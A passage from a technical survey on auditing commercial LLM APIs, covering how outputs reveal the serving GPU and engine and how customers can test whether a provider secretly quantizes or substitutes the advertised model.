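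Near ties of this kind also exist on commercial services. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent single-token prompts to 131 endpoints, three times each at temperature zero, and looked for prompts that drew more than one answer. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The share was 78% when they included reasoning models that they could test only by paying for some reasoning tokens. A prompt that worked on one provider's copy of a model was also more likely to work on another provider's copy (an odds ratio of 2.4), but there was almost no relation between different models. An investigator can therefore look for sensitive prompts on a reference system and expect some of them to work on the target. However, the answers to these prompts also vary from run to run, so a single answer proves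 very little.

### Accuracy with and without sampling

The experiment covered four engines, six attention kernels and three GPUs (H100, A100 and L4). Not every engine can run every kernel, which left ten working engine-kernel pairs. Each pair ran on all three GPUs, giving 30 configurations.

| Attention kernel | Engines that ran it |
|---|---|
| FlashInfer | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |
| FlashAttention | vLLM, SGLang |
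| Triton | vLLM, SGLang |
| TRTLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
| PyTorch | LMDeploy |
| Turbomind | LMDeploy |

The models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all in BF16. Under greedy decoding, the classifiers identified all three components perfectly with as few as 113 prompts. Always guessing the same GPU would be right a third of the time, and always guessing FlashInfer, or always guessing vLLM, would be right for 30% of the configurations.

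Sampling makes the GPU much harder to identify. Average accuracy for the GPU was 78% at temperature 0.3, 59% at 0.6 and 58% at 0.9. The abstract's claim that identification is reliable even at non-zero temperature is therefore too strong for the GPU. An error rate of about 40% at temperature 0.9 is far too high to justify accusing a provider, although the classifier could help an attacker who only needs a good first guess.

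A small calculation shows why sampling hurts so much. Suppose two tokens tie exactly on one GPU, and on another GPU one of them leads by a single BF16 rounding step of 0.125. Under greedy decoding, the second GPU produces the leading token every time. When sampling, the engine divides the logits by the temperature T before computing probabilities, so the leading token's share of the two is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.125 / T)),

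which is 60% at T = 0.3, 55% at 0.6 and 53% at 0.9, against 50% for a tie. With 20 repetitions of the prompt, chance alone moves the observed share by about 11 percentage points. No single prompt can separate the two GPUs on that basis, and the classifier has to add up weak evidence from many.

Wimbauer and colleagues repeated each prompt and found that accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 repetitions, depending on the model. If 113 prompts were enough, identification would take 1,130 to 2,260 requests, but they note that some cases need several hundred prompts. A provider might notice or limit that much traffic, and a later section weighs this defence.

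The engine is probably easier to recognise than the GPU because engines differ in more than rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on one H100 in FP16, with greedy decoding and one request at a time, changing only the engine. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 73.5% with LMDeploy and about 78% with vLLM and SGLang, three of the engines that Wimbauer and colleagues used. It scored 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for home computers. The paper traces such differences partly to numerical drift and partly to the engines' default settings, including how each engine processes logits before choosing a token. Providers can change these defaults, so a classifier that has learned to recognise vLLM by them might miss a vLLM server with other settings. The references should therefore include a few variants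 of each engine.

### When the references do not match the service

To measure the effect of an unknown batch size, Wimbauer and colleagues trained the classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested them on batches of 256, with greedy decoding.

| Model | Engine | Attention kernel | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 77% | 68% |

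The drop they call marginal is small for Qwen2.5-7B, but on Qwen3-4B the GPU classifier went from making no mistakes to being wrong about one time in three. The test is also easier than working with a public service, where the batch size changes from moment to moment. An investigator can't assume that a batch size between two tested sizes will behave like them. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen3-8B prompt gave the same greedy answer alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different one, from token 58 onwards, in a batch of 8. This was a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often such jumps happen.

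Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks in BF16, and their results help compare the hardware trace with this noise. On a single GPU, changing the mix of requests in a batch changed 0 to 25% of answers. For 31 to 100% of problems, at least two of the three GPUs tested gave different answers. Counting a disagreement between any two GPUs makes the second figure somewhat larger, but it exceeded the first in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Batch effects therefore weaken the evidence of which GPU was used but don't eliminate it, at least when the investigator can compare many answers.

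A mismatch in temperature lowers accuracy far more. When Wimbauer and colleagues trained at one of the three sampling temperatures and tested at another, accuracy fell to 38–49% for the engine, 30–38% for the attention kernel, and 34–42% for the GPU, where the low end is almost exactly chance. They point out that services often leave the temperature at its default, and that an investigator can estimate it by sending a prompt repeatedly and seeing how much the answers vary. Because accuracy falls so steeply, it would be worth estimating the temperature carefully before building the references.

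If the service lets customers choose the temperature, the investigator can set it to zero. The references should then also use exactly zero, because Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many commercial endpoints behaved differently at zero than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest. They suspect the software has special rules for that setting.

### Configurations missing from the references

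A service may also use a component that the investigator has never run. Wimbauer and colleagues simulated this by leaving one component out of training, for example every configuration with an A100, and testing only on configurations that included it. Accuracy fell least for identifying the engine. As with log probabilities, the classifier will mislabel a chip missing from its training data as one that was included.

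This is why they think the method may not work at all against companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which commonly run proprietary serving software. An outsider cannot install that software to record how its answers differ from those of vLLM or SGLang. These companies' main models are also closed, so an outsider could not build a reference system even if the serving software were public.

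The same difficulty affects many providers of open models. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, including 51 managed platforms, which run the model for the customer. All 51 were proprietary. An investigator can download Llama and still have no way to reproduce a commercial platform's serving stack. The best available approach might be to collect known-good answers from the platform while nobody disputes its configuration. That would help to detect a later change, but it would not reveal which GPU the platform used originally.

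The classifier would be more useful if it could at least recognise that a configuration was new. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related problem in *FLIPS*. They had 25 open models write random sequences of two tokens, such as "car" and "sun", and trained a classifier on 57 statistics of the results, many from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. Models are bad at randomness, and how their sequences deviate from it depends on the model, temperature, system prompt and number format. Among 237 known combinations of these, the classifier identified the right one 77% of the time from 32 queries. When about a tenth of the combinations were left out of training, the system flagged 41% of the samples from those combinations as unfamiliar, but only 23% of its flags were correct. Most of the omitted combinations differed from a known one in just one setting,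 as would probably be the case when a provider swaps one GPU for another.

### Number formats, larger models and hidden reasoning

Wimbauer and colleagues ran everything in BF16, so their accuracies do not cover services that use FP16, FP8 or 4-bit weights. A different format could easily cause classification errors. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of their three models, Du and colleagues found that every greedy answer changed between BF16 and FP16. A service running it in FP16 would give answers unlike any of the references, and the GPU classifier would still output a GPU. References in several formats might solve this, but they would multiply the number of systems to run.

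A model's number format leaves a trace in its text. At temperature 1 and without a system prompt, Richardeau and colleagues correctly identified 87% of samples from 4-bit versions and 61% from FP8 versions. All their models ran under vLLM on A100s, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for a service whose hardware is also unknown.

The evidence is also limited by model size. The largest of the three models has 7 billion parameters, while many commercial services run models large enough to need several GPUs, so the parallel layout could differ too. Pape and colleagues saw the engine change scores on models of up to 30 billion parameters, so recognition of the engine may well carry over to larger models. There is less evidence for the GPU. The three GPUs also come from three different Nvidia architectures, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than GPUs of the same architecture.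 The two cards of one architecture in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* often produced different tokens, so it may still be possible to distinguish such cards, but not the variants of the A100 that agree bit for bit.

Reasoning models pose a different problem because some services hide the reasoning that comes before the answer. Chauvin and colleagues had to give up on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints serving OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b because they could not see the first token the model produced. Rounding differences in the hidden text can still affect the visible answer, but by then the model may have written thousands of tokens, each of which batch size and sampling could also have changed.

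## Checking the promised precision without the provider's help

Many customers want to know whether an endpoint runs the advertised model in the advertised number format, but do not mind which GPU it uses. They therefore need a test that detects altered weights but does not react when an honest provider changes its chip or engine.

Quantizing a model reduces the hardware a provider needs to serve it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in BF16, at two bytes per weight, 70 GB in an 8-bit format and 35 GB in a 4-bit one. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the BF16 version needs at least two of them, the 8-bit version barely fits on one, and the 4-bit version leaves more than half of one chip's memory free for users' requests. The chip must also read the weights from memory each time it produces a token for a batch of users, so smaller weights usually mean faster answers. Cai, Shi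 and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe these savings as a reason to quantize covertly. They also describe cruder substitutions, such as serving Llama-3.1-70B under the name of the 405B version, and point out that an overloaded provider may reroute requests without meaning to deceive.

### Asking the model and running benchmarks

Asking a model about itself is an unreliable way to check its precision. Cai and colleagues asked several open models and FP8 copies of them to identify themselves, 500 times each. The models named their family and developer, which are the same for both versions. For questions about parameter count or quantization, the success rate was below 5%. Quantization usually happens after training, so the model has no information about it. The provider can also use a system prompt to instruct the model to give another name.

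Benchmarks are not much better at revealing a change in precision. Cai and colleagues ran five open models and their FP8 copies on four benchmarks at temperature 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, and its FP8 copy scored 87.5% with a standard deviation of 2.0. On the harder MATH problems, both scored 35.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the FP8 copy scored 3.7 points higher than the original.

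The largest loss was on a small model, Llama-3-8B, whose MATH score fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. However, the FP8 copy scored exactly the same in all four runs, which is odd at that temperature and suggests that the runs were not independent. Even if a drop of this size were real, a provider that does not disclose its temperature could blame a higher temperature, which also lowers scores. A dishonest provider could also recognise the public questions and send only those to the full-precision model.

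Trained text classifiers also fail to detect quantization. Cai and colleagues collected 10,000 training answers from each version of four models and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the original from its FP8 or INT8 copy. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, while guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when telling different models apart, and about 80% when telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. In ordinary conversation, quantization changes a model's style too little to detect from a single answer.

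### Comparing many answers with a reference

A customer might instead run the model locally and check whether its output is identical to the service's. When Cai and colleagues tried this with greedy decoding on 100 prompts, the commercial services' output never exactly matched that of their local copy. (The next section covers replay methods that allow for such differences.) Statistical tests avoid this problem by checking whether two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

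Model equality testing is the best-known test of this kind. It needs only text from the service, plus answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference. The investigator measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then computes

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

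The result, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when the two distributions are the same, apart from sampling error. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the reference says "yes" 60% of the time while the service says it 50% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.52, two service answers with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02. To check whether sampling error could explain a value, the investigator shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large, the test flags the service.

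Cai and colleagues tried this on INT8 copies of Llama models, with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. On the smaller models, the test's power (its chance of flagging a real substitution) stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it flags honest services. Power was higher on the 70-billion-parameter models, but it fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of answers came from the INT8 copy and the rest from the original model. Mixing is so effective because, when a provider downgrades a share ε of its requests, the difference between the two distributions is multiplied by ε and the squared discrepancy by ε². In the one-token example, downgrading a fifth of requests would reduce the squared discrepancy from 0.02 to 0.0008.

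Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request by using the reference model's own probabilities. The investigator sends a prompt to the service once and runs it 100 times on a local copy of that model. To score each answer, the local model ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely at every position, and the investigator averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that appear. A four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores ln(3)/4, or about 0.27.

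The next step is to rank the service's answer among the 100 local ones. If 37 local answers score lower and 2 tie with it, a random draw sets its position between 0.37 and 0.39. Over many prompts, an honest service's positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a quantized one's may bunch up, for example near 1 if its answers contain more unlikely tokens. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard check for evenness, adds up the squared gaps between the sorted positions and where evenly spread ones would lie.

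Zhu and colleagues allowed each test 100 requests to the service and varied the share of requests that went to the quantized copy from 0 to 100%. The figures below show the power averaged over all shares. For comparison, a test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05. The rank-based test scored about 0.89 on an easier task, detecting a hidden system prompt designed to disable a model's safeguards.

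| Model | Format | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test is useful for detecting 4-bit weights, but on 8-bit Gemma and Mistral it did no better than chance. If an endpoint serving either of these models passes, the customer has learned almost nothing about whether it uses 8 or 16 bits. The score also depends on the prompts. Using mathematics problems instead of ordinary conversation raised the score for 8-bit Llama to 0.25, while programming tasks lowered the score for 4-bit Gemma to 0.14.

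Changing the hardware has little effect on the test, as it should for a precision check. When Zhu and colleagues moved the unmodified models from an A6000 to an A100, their test flagged them in 6 to 9% of trials, not far above the intended 5%. Model equality testing flagged them in 8 to 14%. Zhu and colleagues' test is sensitive to formatting, however. One provider's software dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character, and the test flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

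### Tracking log probabilities over time

An investigator can detect smaller changes if the service returns log probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider comparing these the strongest check that relies on software alone, although their own measurements also differed between an A100 and an H100 and between engines. The investigator needs a reference model to check whether the current format is the promised one, but can detect a change by comparing the endpoint's log probabilities with its earlier ones.

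Log probability tracking, the method behind the two-week experiment with the letter "x" described earlier, works this way. The investigator sends the same very short prompt at intervals, asks for a single token and compares the average log probabilities before and after a given date. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations that appeared in that experiment. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the investigator has 50 from each period. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

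0.1 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.02,

so a lasting shift of 0.06 would be hard to explain by chance. This assumes that the readings are independent. They may not be if the provider's traffic follows a daily pattern, so it would be sensible to compare the same hours of the day.

Switching from BF16 to FP8 would probably cause such a shift, but moving an unchanged model to a new GPU might too. A provider that had used FP8 from the start would cause none. Tracking is therefore most useful for helping customers decide when to run a fuller test, and it costs very little to leave running.

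### How many queries an audit needs

The tests so far use a number of queries their designers fixed in advance, which is a problem if the provider downgrades only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proposes IRIS, a text-only method that estimates, before the investigator contacts the suspect service, how many queries are needed.

Like the method of Richardeau and colleagues, IRIS recognises models by how they respond to requests for random output. The investigator asks a trusted copy of the model, and any likely substitutes, for strings such as 16 random zeros and ones. A classifier trained on up to 179 features of these strings then estimates the probability that a given answer came from the trusted model. If that probability is below a preset threshold, the answer counts as a sign of substitution.

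Let ε be the share of requests that the provider downgrades, and q the tell rate, meaning the chance that a downgraded answer is a tell. Each query then produces a tell with a probability of at least εq. The chance that m independent queries produce none is at most

(1 − εq)^m ≤ exp(−εqm).

To keep this chance below δ, the investigator needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

Zhang, Zhang and Qin measured q for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, against the FP16 original. With the 16-symbol strings q was 0.42. If the provider downgrades a tenth of requests and the investigator accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the formula gives

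m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 3.00 / 0.042 ≈ 71.3,

or 72 queries. The 95% confidence interval for q ran from 0.27 to 0.52, so the true number could be anywhere from 58 to 111.

A second probe asked for a whole number between 1 and 100, and its tell rate was only 0.06. The same formula gives 3.00 / 0.006, or 500 queries, seven times as many as for the first probe, but the second probe is useless here even with that many because honest answers can be tells too. The paper puts this false-positive floor at about 5%, which is within the second probe's confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.11, so there is no good evidence that the 4-bit copy produces more tells than the original. When the researchers removed the features that depend on an answer's length and format, the second probe's tell rate fell to zero, while the first probe's fell only to 0.37.

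The floor is also a problem for the figure of 72. The formula gives enough queries that a downgraded service will probably produce at least one tell, but it doesn't account for tells from an honest service. If 5% of honest answers are tells, an honest service will produce at least one in 72 queries with a probability of 1 − 0.95^72, or 97.5%. The paper's theorem covers this with a second condition. To accuse on a single tell with a 5% false positive rate, the investigator needs an honest tell rate below 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. The quantization experiment did not establish a rate that low.

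With a floor of 5%, the investigator has to count tells and test whether their rate exceeds 5%. If a tenth of requests go to the 4-bit copy, the first probe's tell rate rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 42% = 8.7%, and the second probe's rises from 5% to 5.1%. The last two columns below use these rates and a 5% chance of each kind of error.

| Tell rate q | One tell expected, a tenth downgraded | Counting tells, a tenth downgraded | Counting tells, everything downgraded |
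|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 72 | about 490 | 13 |
| 0.06 | 500 | about 520,000 | about 5,600 |

So 72 queries are enough only under favourable conditions, and several hundred is a safer plan for a partial downgrade. That many queries would still cost little, since each answer is only 16 symbols long. A larger experiment by Zhang, Zhang and Qin supports the more cautious figure. They mixed answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, excluding pairs of models that were too similar, and counted tells in 80 queries. The test detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of the answers came from another model, but only 30% of the time when 10% did. Its average false positive rate was 1.7%. The substitutes were entirely different models, which should be easier to detect than a quantized copy of the same one.

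A stricter threshold might bring the number of queries back down to 72 if q stays high, but the investigator would have to show that tells are rare enough in honest answers. Under the paper's bound, an investigator who finds no tells in 3,000 honest answers can justify at most 50 queries. Justifying 72 would take about 4,300 honest answers with no tells.

Larger models may be easier to check. In a new comparison of 4-bit and FP16 copies, without the length features, the tell rate on the 16-symbol strings was 0.35 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, 0.74 for the 1.7-billion version and 1.00 for the 4-billion. The experiment covered only three small models of one family, with 100 answers per probe from each copy, and did not include 8-bit weights.

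Some evidence suggests that 8-bit weights can be detected from the output of larger models. Zhang, Zhang and Qin applied a simple text classifier to an existing collection of completions and separated INT8 from FP16 on Llama-3-70B with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.45. The 70B result is hard to reconcile with the near-chance accuracy that Cai and colleagues found for INT8 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, though the prompts differed. The control comparison between FP16 and FP32 gave an AUC of 0.37 when it should have given about 0.5, so the estimates may be quite noisy.

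The reference must also match the service in everything except precision. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared Qwen3-8B on a home engine with the same model on a commercial gateway, and could tell them apart from a single answer with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.95, depending on the probe. They attribute this to the home copy's quantization and to a sampling setting that excludes unlikely tokens. On OpenRouter, they could distinguish some endpoints with different declared formats, but every such pair also involved two different providers. They could also perfectly distinguish two providers that both declared FP8 for the same Mistral model. An alarm from IRIS means that the two setups differ, and only a controlled reference can show that precision is the reason.

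The formula also assumes that the provider decides on each request separately. In a simulation with 30% of requests diverted, power fell from 100% to 77% when the provider sent requests to the same model in blocks of about 16. Spreading the queries over several sessions and days should help. The investigator also needs a temperature well above zero, because repeating a prompt under greedy decoding mostly produces the same string. The prompts are also easy to detect. A simple filter recognised all 13 undisguised prompts, so a provider could answer those honestly and downgrade everything else. Rewording helps only partly, since the filter still caught three of four disguised versions.

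### Identifying the model is not identifying its precision

Other cheap audits identify models by asking for ordinary words. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used 96 questions that asked for one-word replies, such as "Name a bird" and "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has a few unusual ones that it repeats, such as "petrichor" for a smell where others say "lavender". Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then used those counts to find the model most likely to have produced an endpoint's answers. Forty answers, one per question, identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance.

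*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares whole distributions of answers instead. It uses ten tasks in four languages, giving 40 cells, and scores an endpoint by the distance between its answer distribution and the reference's, averaged across cells. With all 40 cells, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight cells, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

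A quantized copy will usually pass such a test, because it still resembles its original more than it resembles any other model. Parikh checked 96 endpoints that declared formats from BF16 down to 4-bit, or declared none, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. A match supports the claim about the model but cannot confirm the format, because an endpoint could advertise BF16, serve 4-bit weights and still match.

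Finer comparisons between providers of the same model do find differences. Parikh's comparison flagged 18 endpoints that still matched their advertised model, and one cause was whether the provider had turned on the model's reasoning. Bruckner argues that quantization changes the probabilities that his questions sample, and he found that 10 of 34 pairs of providers differed by more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. But he did not compare two formats of one model with everything else held fixed, so his results do not show how much of the difference comes from precision. Richardeau and colleagues did keep the engine and GPU fixed, and their partial success in recognising FP8 suggests that short answers carry some information about the number format.

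Hidden system prompts complicate all these comparisons. Even the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 9 points. He also cites results from AgentProv, another auditing method, in which an added prompt made model equality testing reject honest models 67% of the time and made the rank-based test reject them 53% of the time. An investigator should therefore compare the number of input tokens billed with the length of the message sent. A surplus suggests added text, although some models could state the current date with no extra tokens billed for it.

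### Choosing a test

The best choice depends on what the service returns and how large a change the customer needs to detect. The query counts below include only queries to the service, and the rank-based test also needs 100 local answers for each query.

| Method | Access | Queries to the service | Smallest change it has detected or can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Text and known scores | Full benchmark, repeated | A much weaker model; FP8 scores mostly overlap with the original's |
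| Model equality testing | Text and reference answers | 100 in the comparison above | 4-bit weights, or INT8 on a 70-billion-parameter model if most requests use it |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 | 4-bit weights; misses 8-bit Gemma and Mistral |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities and earlier readings | One token per reading, repeated | A lasting shift larger than the noise, from any cause |
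| IRIS | Text and reference answers | 13 if everything is 4-bit; 72 to about 490 if a tenth is | 4-bit weights on small Qwen3 models |
| One-word fingerprints | Text and stored profiles | 40 to 240 | A different model; format untested |

A customer with text-only access can check for 4-bit weights at little cost, especially if the provider uses them for every request. For 8-bit weights, none of the text-only tests is reliable, so the customer will need to replay the service's answers token by token on a reference system.

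## Checking the promised precision by replaying the computation

Replay can detect the 8-bit weights that text-only statistical tests miss. A verifier feeds the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures, at each position, how far the provider's token is from the one the copy would have chosen. Anyone with the weights can do this, such as a customer who has downloaded an open model or a developer checking its own servers.

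The copy continues from the provider's text, not from its own. If a near tie makes the two disagree at token 40, the verifier keeps the provider's token and checks token 41 in the same context the provider had. A rounding difference therefore costs one token, whereas it spoiled the rest of the answer when Cai and colleagues compared whole texts. Replay is also fast, because the copy already has all the tokens and can process them together, as in prefill. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the throughput of prefill at 3 to 10 times that of token-by-token generation. (Their own use for replay is to catch a thief who hides stolen weights in a model's answers, which a later section covers.)

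### Scoring a token against a shared seed

Under greedy decoding, the provider should always choose the token with the highest logit. Sampling allows many tokens, so the verifier also needs the random numbers the provider drew. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced Token-DiFR, a method in which the provider and verifier generate the same random numbers from a shared seed, the starting value of a random-number generator.

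The method builds on Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM uses. For every candidate token i, the engine draws a random number u(i) between 0 and 1, converts it to Gumbel noise, g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)), and picks the token with the highest total

s(i) = z(i) + T · g(i),

where z(i) is the logit and T the temperature. Over many draws, this selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. But once the seed has fixed the noise, only one token can win. The verifier computes the totals again with its own logits and the same noise. If v is the verifier's winner and c is the token the provider claims to have drawn, the score is

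margin = [z(v) + T · g(v)] − [z(c) + T · g(c)].

The margin is zero when the tokens match, and small when the two totals are close. The example below uses invented numbers for one token at temperature 1.

| Candidate | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Probability without the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 18.0 | 0.20 | 18.20 | 60% |
| grey | 17.5 | 0.65 | 18.15 | 37% |
| green | 15.0 | −0.10 | 14.90 | 3% |

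The verifier's token is "blue". If the provider returned "grey", the margin is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. BF16 logits of this size are 0.125 apart, so if the logit for "grey" came out one step higher on the provider's GPU, its total would be 18.275 and it would win. If the provider returned "green", the margin is 3.30, far too large for one or two rounding steps to explain. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that "green" had a 3% chance, and honest sampling often produces tokens that unlikely.

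Most honest mismatches are near ties like "grey", as *MarginGate* (2026) also found for greedy decoding in BF16. But a few honest tokens have margins of 2 or more, and the sampling filters probably cause many of these. Most services exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, and a rounding difference can put a token just inside the cutoff on one machine and just outside it on another. When the verifier's filter excludes the provider's token, the margin is infinite.

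A few such tokens would dominate an average, so the verifier clips the margins, counting any margin above a cap as equal to the cap. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap at a high percentile of the margins in honest runs. The 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting quantization. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, that percentile is about 0.12, so "green" would count as 0.12 and "grey" still as 0.05. A much higher cap worked better for finding a rare software fault that produces a few very wrong tokens. A well-chosen cap sometimes reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

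The verifier then averages the clipped margins over a batch of tokens and compares the result with a threshold, which also comes from honest runs. If 1% of honest batches score above the threshold, the false positive rate is 1% per batch. This holds only if the honest runs use a setup similar to the provider's, and meeting that condition is much of the method's difficulty.

### How many tokens the check needs

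Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts at temperature 1, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The honest runs used BF16 on one or four H200 or A100 GPUs. They ran in vLLM, except for one set that used the Hugging Face Transformers library. Each suspect run changed one setting, such as switching to an FP8 cache, which stores the results for earlier tokens in 8 bits but does not change the weights.

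With a shared seed, over 98% of an honest provider's tokens typically match the verifier's. On the two smaller models, about 99% matched, compared with 97% for FP8 weights or an FP8 cache and 92 to 93% for 4-bit weights. These differences are more significant than they look, because 76 to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. At most positions, one token is so probable that the random draw makes no difference. In 300 tokens from Llama, a verifier could expect about 2 mismatches from an honest run, 9 with an FP8 cache and 22 with 4-bit weights.

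Detection took the most tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell in the table below gives the ordinary AUC, followed by a stricter version, on the same scale, that considers only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%.

| Output tokens | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
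| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

The paper's headline result for 4-bit weights, an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. Someone who intends to accuse a provider should use the stricter score and collect about 1,000 tokens, or two or three long answers. Detecting an FP8 cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. FP8 weights produced almost the same margins as an FP8 cache on all three models, so detecting them should take about as many, and the paper reports that a few thousand are enough. For a customer who can get the seed, this method is a large improvement on the rank-based test.

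A verifier without the seed can instead use cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the provider's tokens, where p is the probability the trusted copy gives to each. This takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect quantization. Quantization raises the average because the altered model picks tokens to which the original gives low probability, but a provider can cancel the increase by lowering the temperature. On Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.38 for honest runs, 0.40 for a 4-bit copy and 0.37 for the 4-bit copy at temperature 0.89, which reduced detection almost to chance. Lowering the temperature did not lower the average margin, which was 0.05 before the change and 0.06 after, compared with less than 0.005 for honest runs.

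### Comparing internal values

A matching token reveals little about the numbers that led to it. Activation-DiFR, the companion method in the same paper, compares the numbers themselves. While generating an answer, the provider saves a compressed version of the model's activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Both sides use a shared seed to build the same random matrix P, which reduces an activation vector a of 4,096 or more values to k values, often between 2 and 64. The provider sends f = Pa, the verifier computes f′ = Pa′ from its own run, and the distance between them,

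‖f − f′‖,

measures how much the two computations differ. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so a few values can stand in for thousands.

The saving matters because 4,096 values in BF16 take 8,192 bytes per token. For 100,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each, a provider would have to store about 3.4 terabytes. TOPLOC, an earlier method, compresses activations with a locality-sensitive hash, a function that gives similar results for similar inputs. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, Activation-DiFR reached the same accuracy as TOPLOC with 25 to 75% less data.

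Both methods need far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens and a perfect strict score from four. Detecting an FP8 cache took about 16 tokens. Neither method requires the provider's sampling seed.

For the same reason, neither can verify the sampling. The activations depend on the text so far and the forward pass, not on how the engine picks the next token. A provider could compute every activation correctly, then sample at the wrong temperature, and its fingerprints would still match. Activation-DiFR separated runs with the wrong sampling seed from honest ones with an AUC of about 0.85, but the strict score was only 0.51. The classifier was probably detecting hardware differences, because the honest group mixed several hardware setups while each suspect run used just one. Small differences in ordinary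 AUC therefore deserve some suspicion here.

A provider could cheat by generating the answer with a 4-bit copy, then running the real model once over the finished text to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this brings back the costs the provider wanted to avoid. That seems too strong because prefill is several times faster than generation, though the provider would still need memory for the real model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this trick laundering and treats it as something to guard against. Token-DiFR would expose it because the tokens would still come from the 4-bit copy. A verifier who can get both the seed and the fingerprints should therefore use both methods.

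### What knowing the provider's hardware is worth

A verifier whose GPU differs from the provider's has to tolerate the rounding differences between the two, so it can miss a small change in precision. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much fingerprint data a verifier with H200s needs to detect an FP8 cache.

| Target AUC | Provider on A100, bytes per token | Provider on H200, bytes per token | Ratio |
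|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.438 | 0.156 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.219 | 9 |
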